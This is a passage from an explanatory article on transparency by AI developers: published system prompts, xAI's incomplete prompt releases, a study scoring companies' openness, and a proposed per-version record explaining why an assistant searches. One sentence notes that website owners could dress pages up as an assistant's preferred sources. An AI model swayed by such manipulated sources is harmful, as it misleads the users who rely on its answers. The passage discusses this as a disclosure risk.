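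Software could do most of the work of publishing every prompt, which a company might otherwise consider impractical because the text varies with the features each user has turned on. After xAI's published prompts turned out to be incomplete in July 2025, Willison suggested that xAI update them automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. He now runs a script that checks Anthropic's published prompts once a day and records any changes.

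Publishing detailed search rules might also help website owners manipulate an assistant, for example by making their pages look like the sources it prefers. That is a reason to withhold a few lines or show them only to a regulator, but not a good reason to hide whether the company gives its assistant search rules at all.

Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about training data. But a developer could disclose whether it rewarded the model for unnecessary searches and still not list the books it trained on.

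Wan and colleagues think incentives may be the main problem. They scored five large members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. They don't expect market pressure to make companies more open about many of these topics, so they suggest considering new rules.

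xAI's Igor Babuschkin made the case for openness in early 2025. He wrote that the company didn't protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it was asking Grok to do. The post has since been deleted.

### What a useful record would hold

A developer could keep a short record for each version of an assistant and decide separately who should see each part. For example, it could publish the prompt and tool text but share details of the rewards only with a regulator or an outside auditor.

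| Part of the record | What to write down | What it would help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tool text | The exact text the model receives, with the date of each change | Whether an instruction asked for the search |
| Code settings | Forced calls, limits, website filters and routing rules | Whether software required or prevented the search |
| Model version | The exact version, its effort setting and when users received it | Whether the habit began with an upgrade |
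| Call rates | The rate on a fixed set of requests, with and without the prompt's advice on searching | Whether the model searches without being told to |
| Training aims and rewards | When the developer wanted the model to search, and which examples and rewards affected tool calls | Whether training caused the habit, and whether anyone intended it |
| Unexplained habits | What the model does, how often, and which causes the developer has ruled out | Whether a user has found something new |
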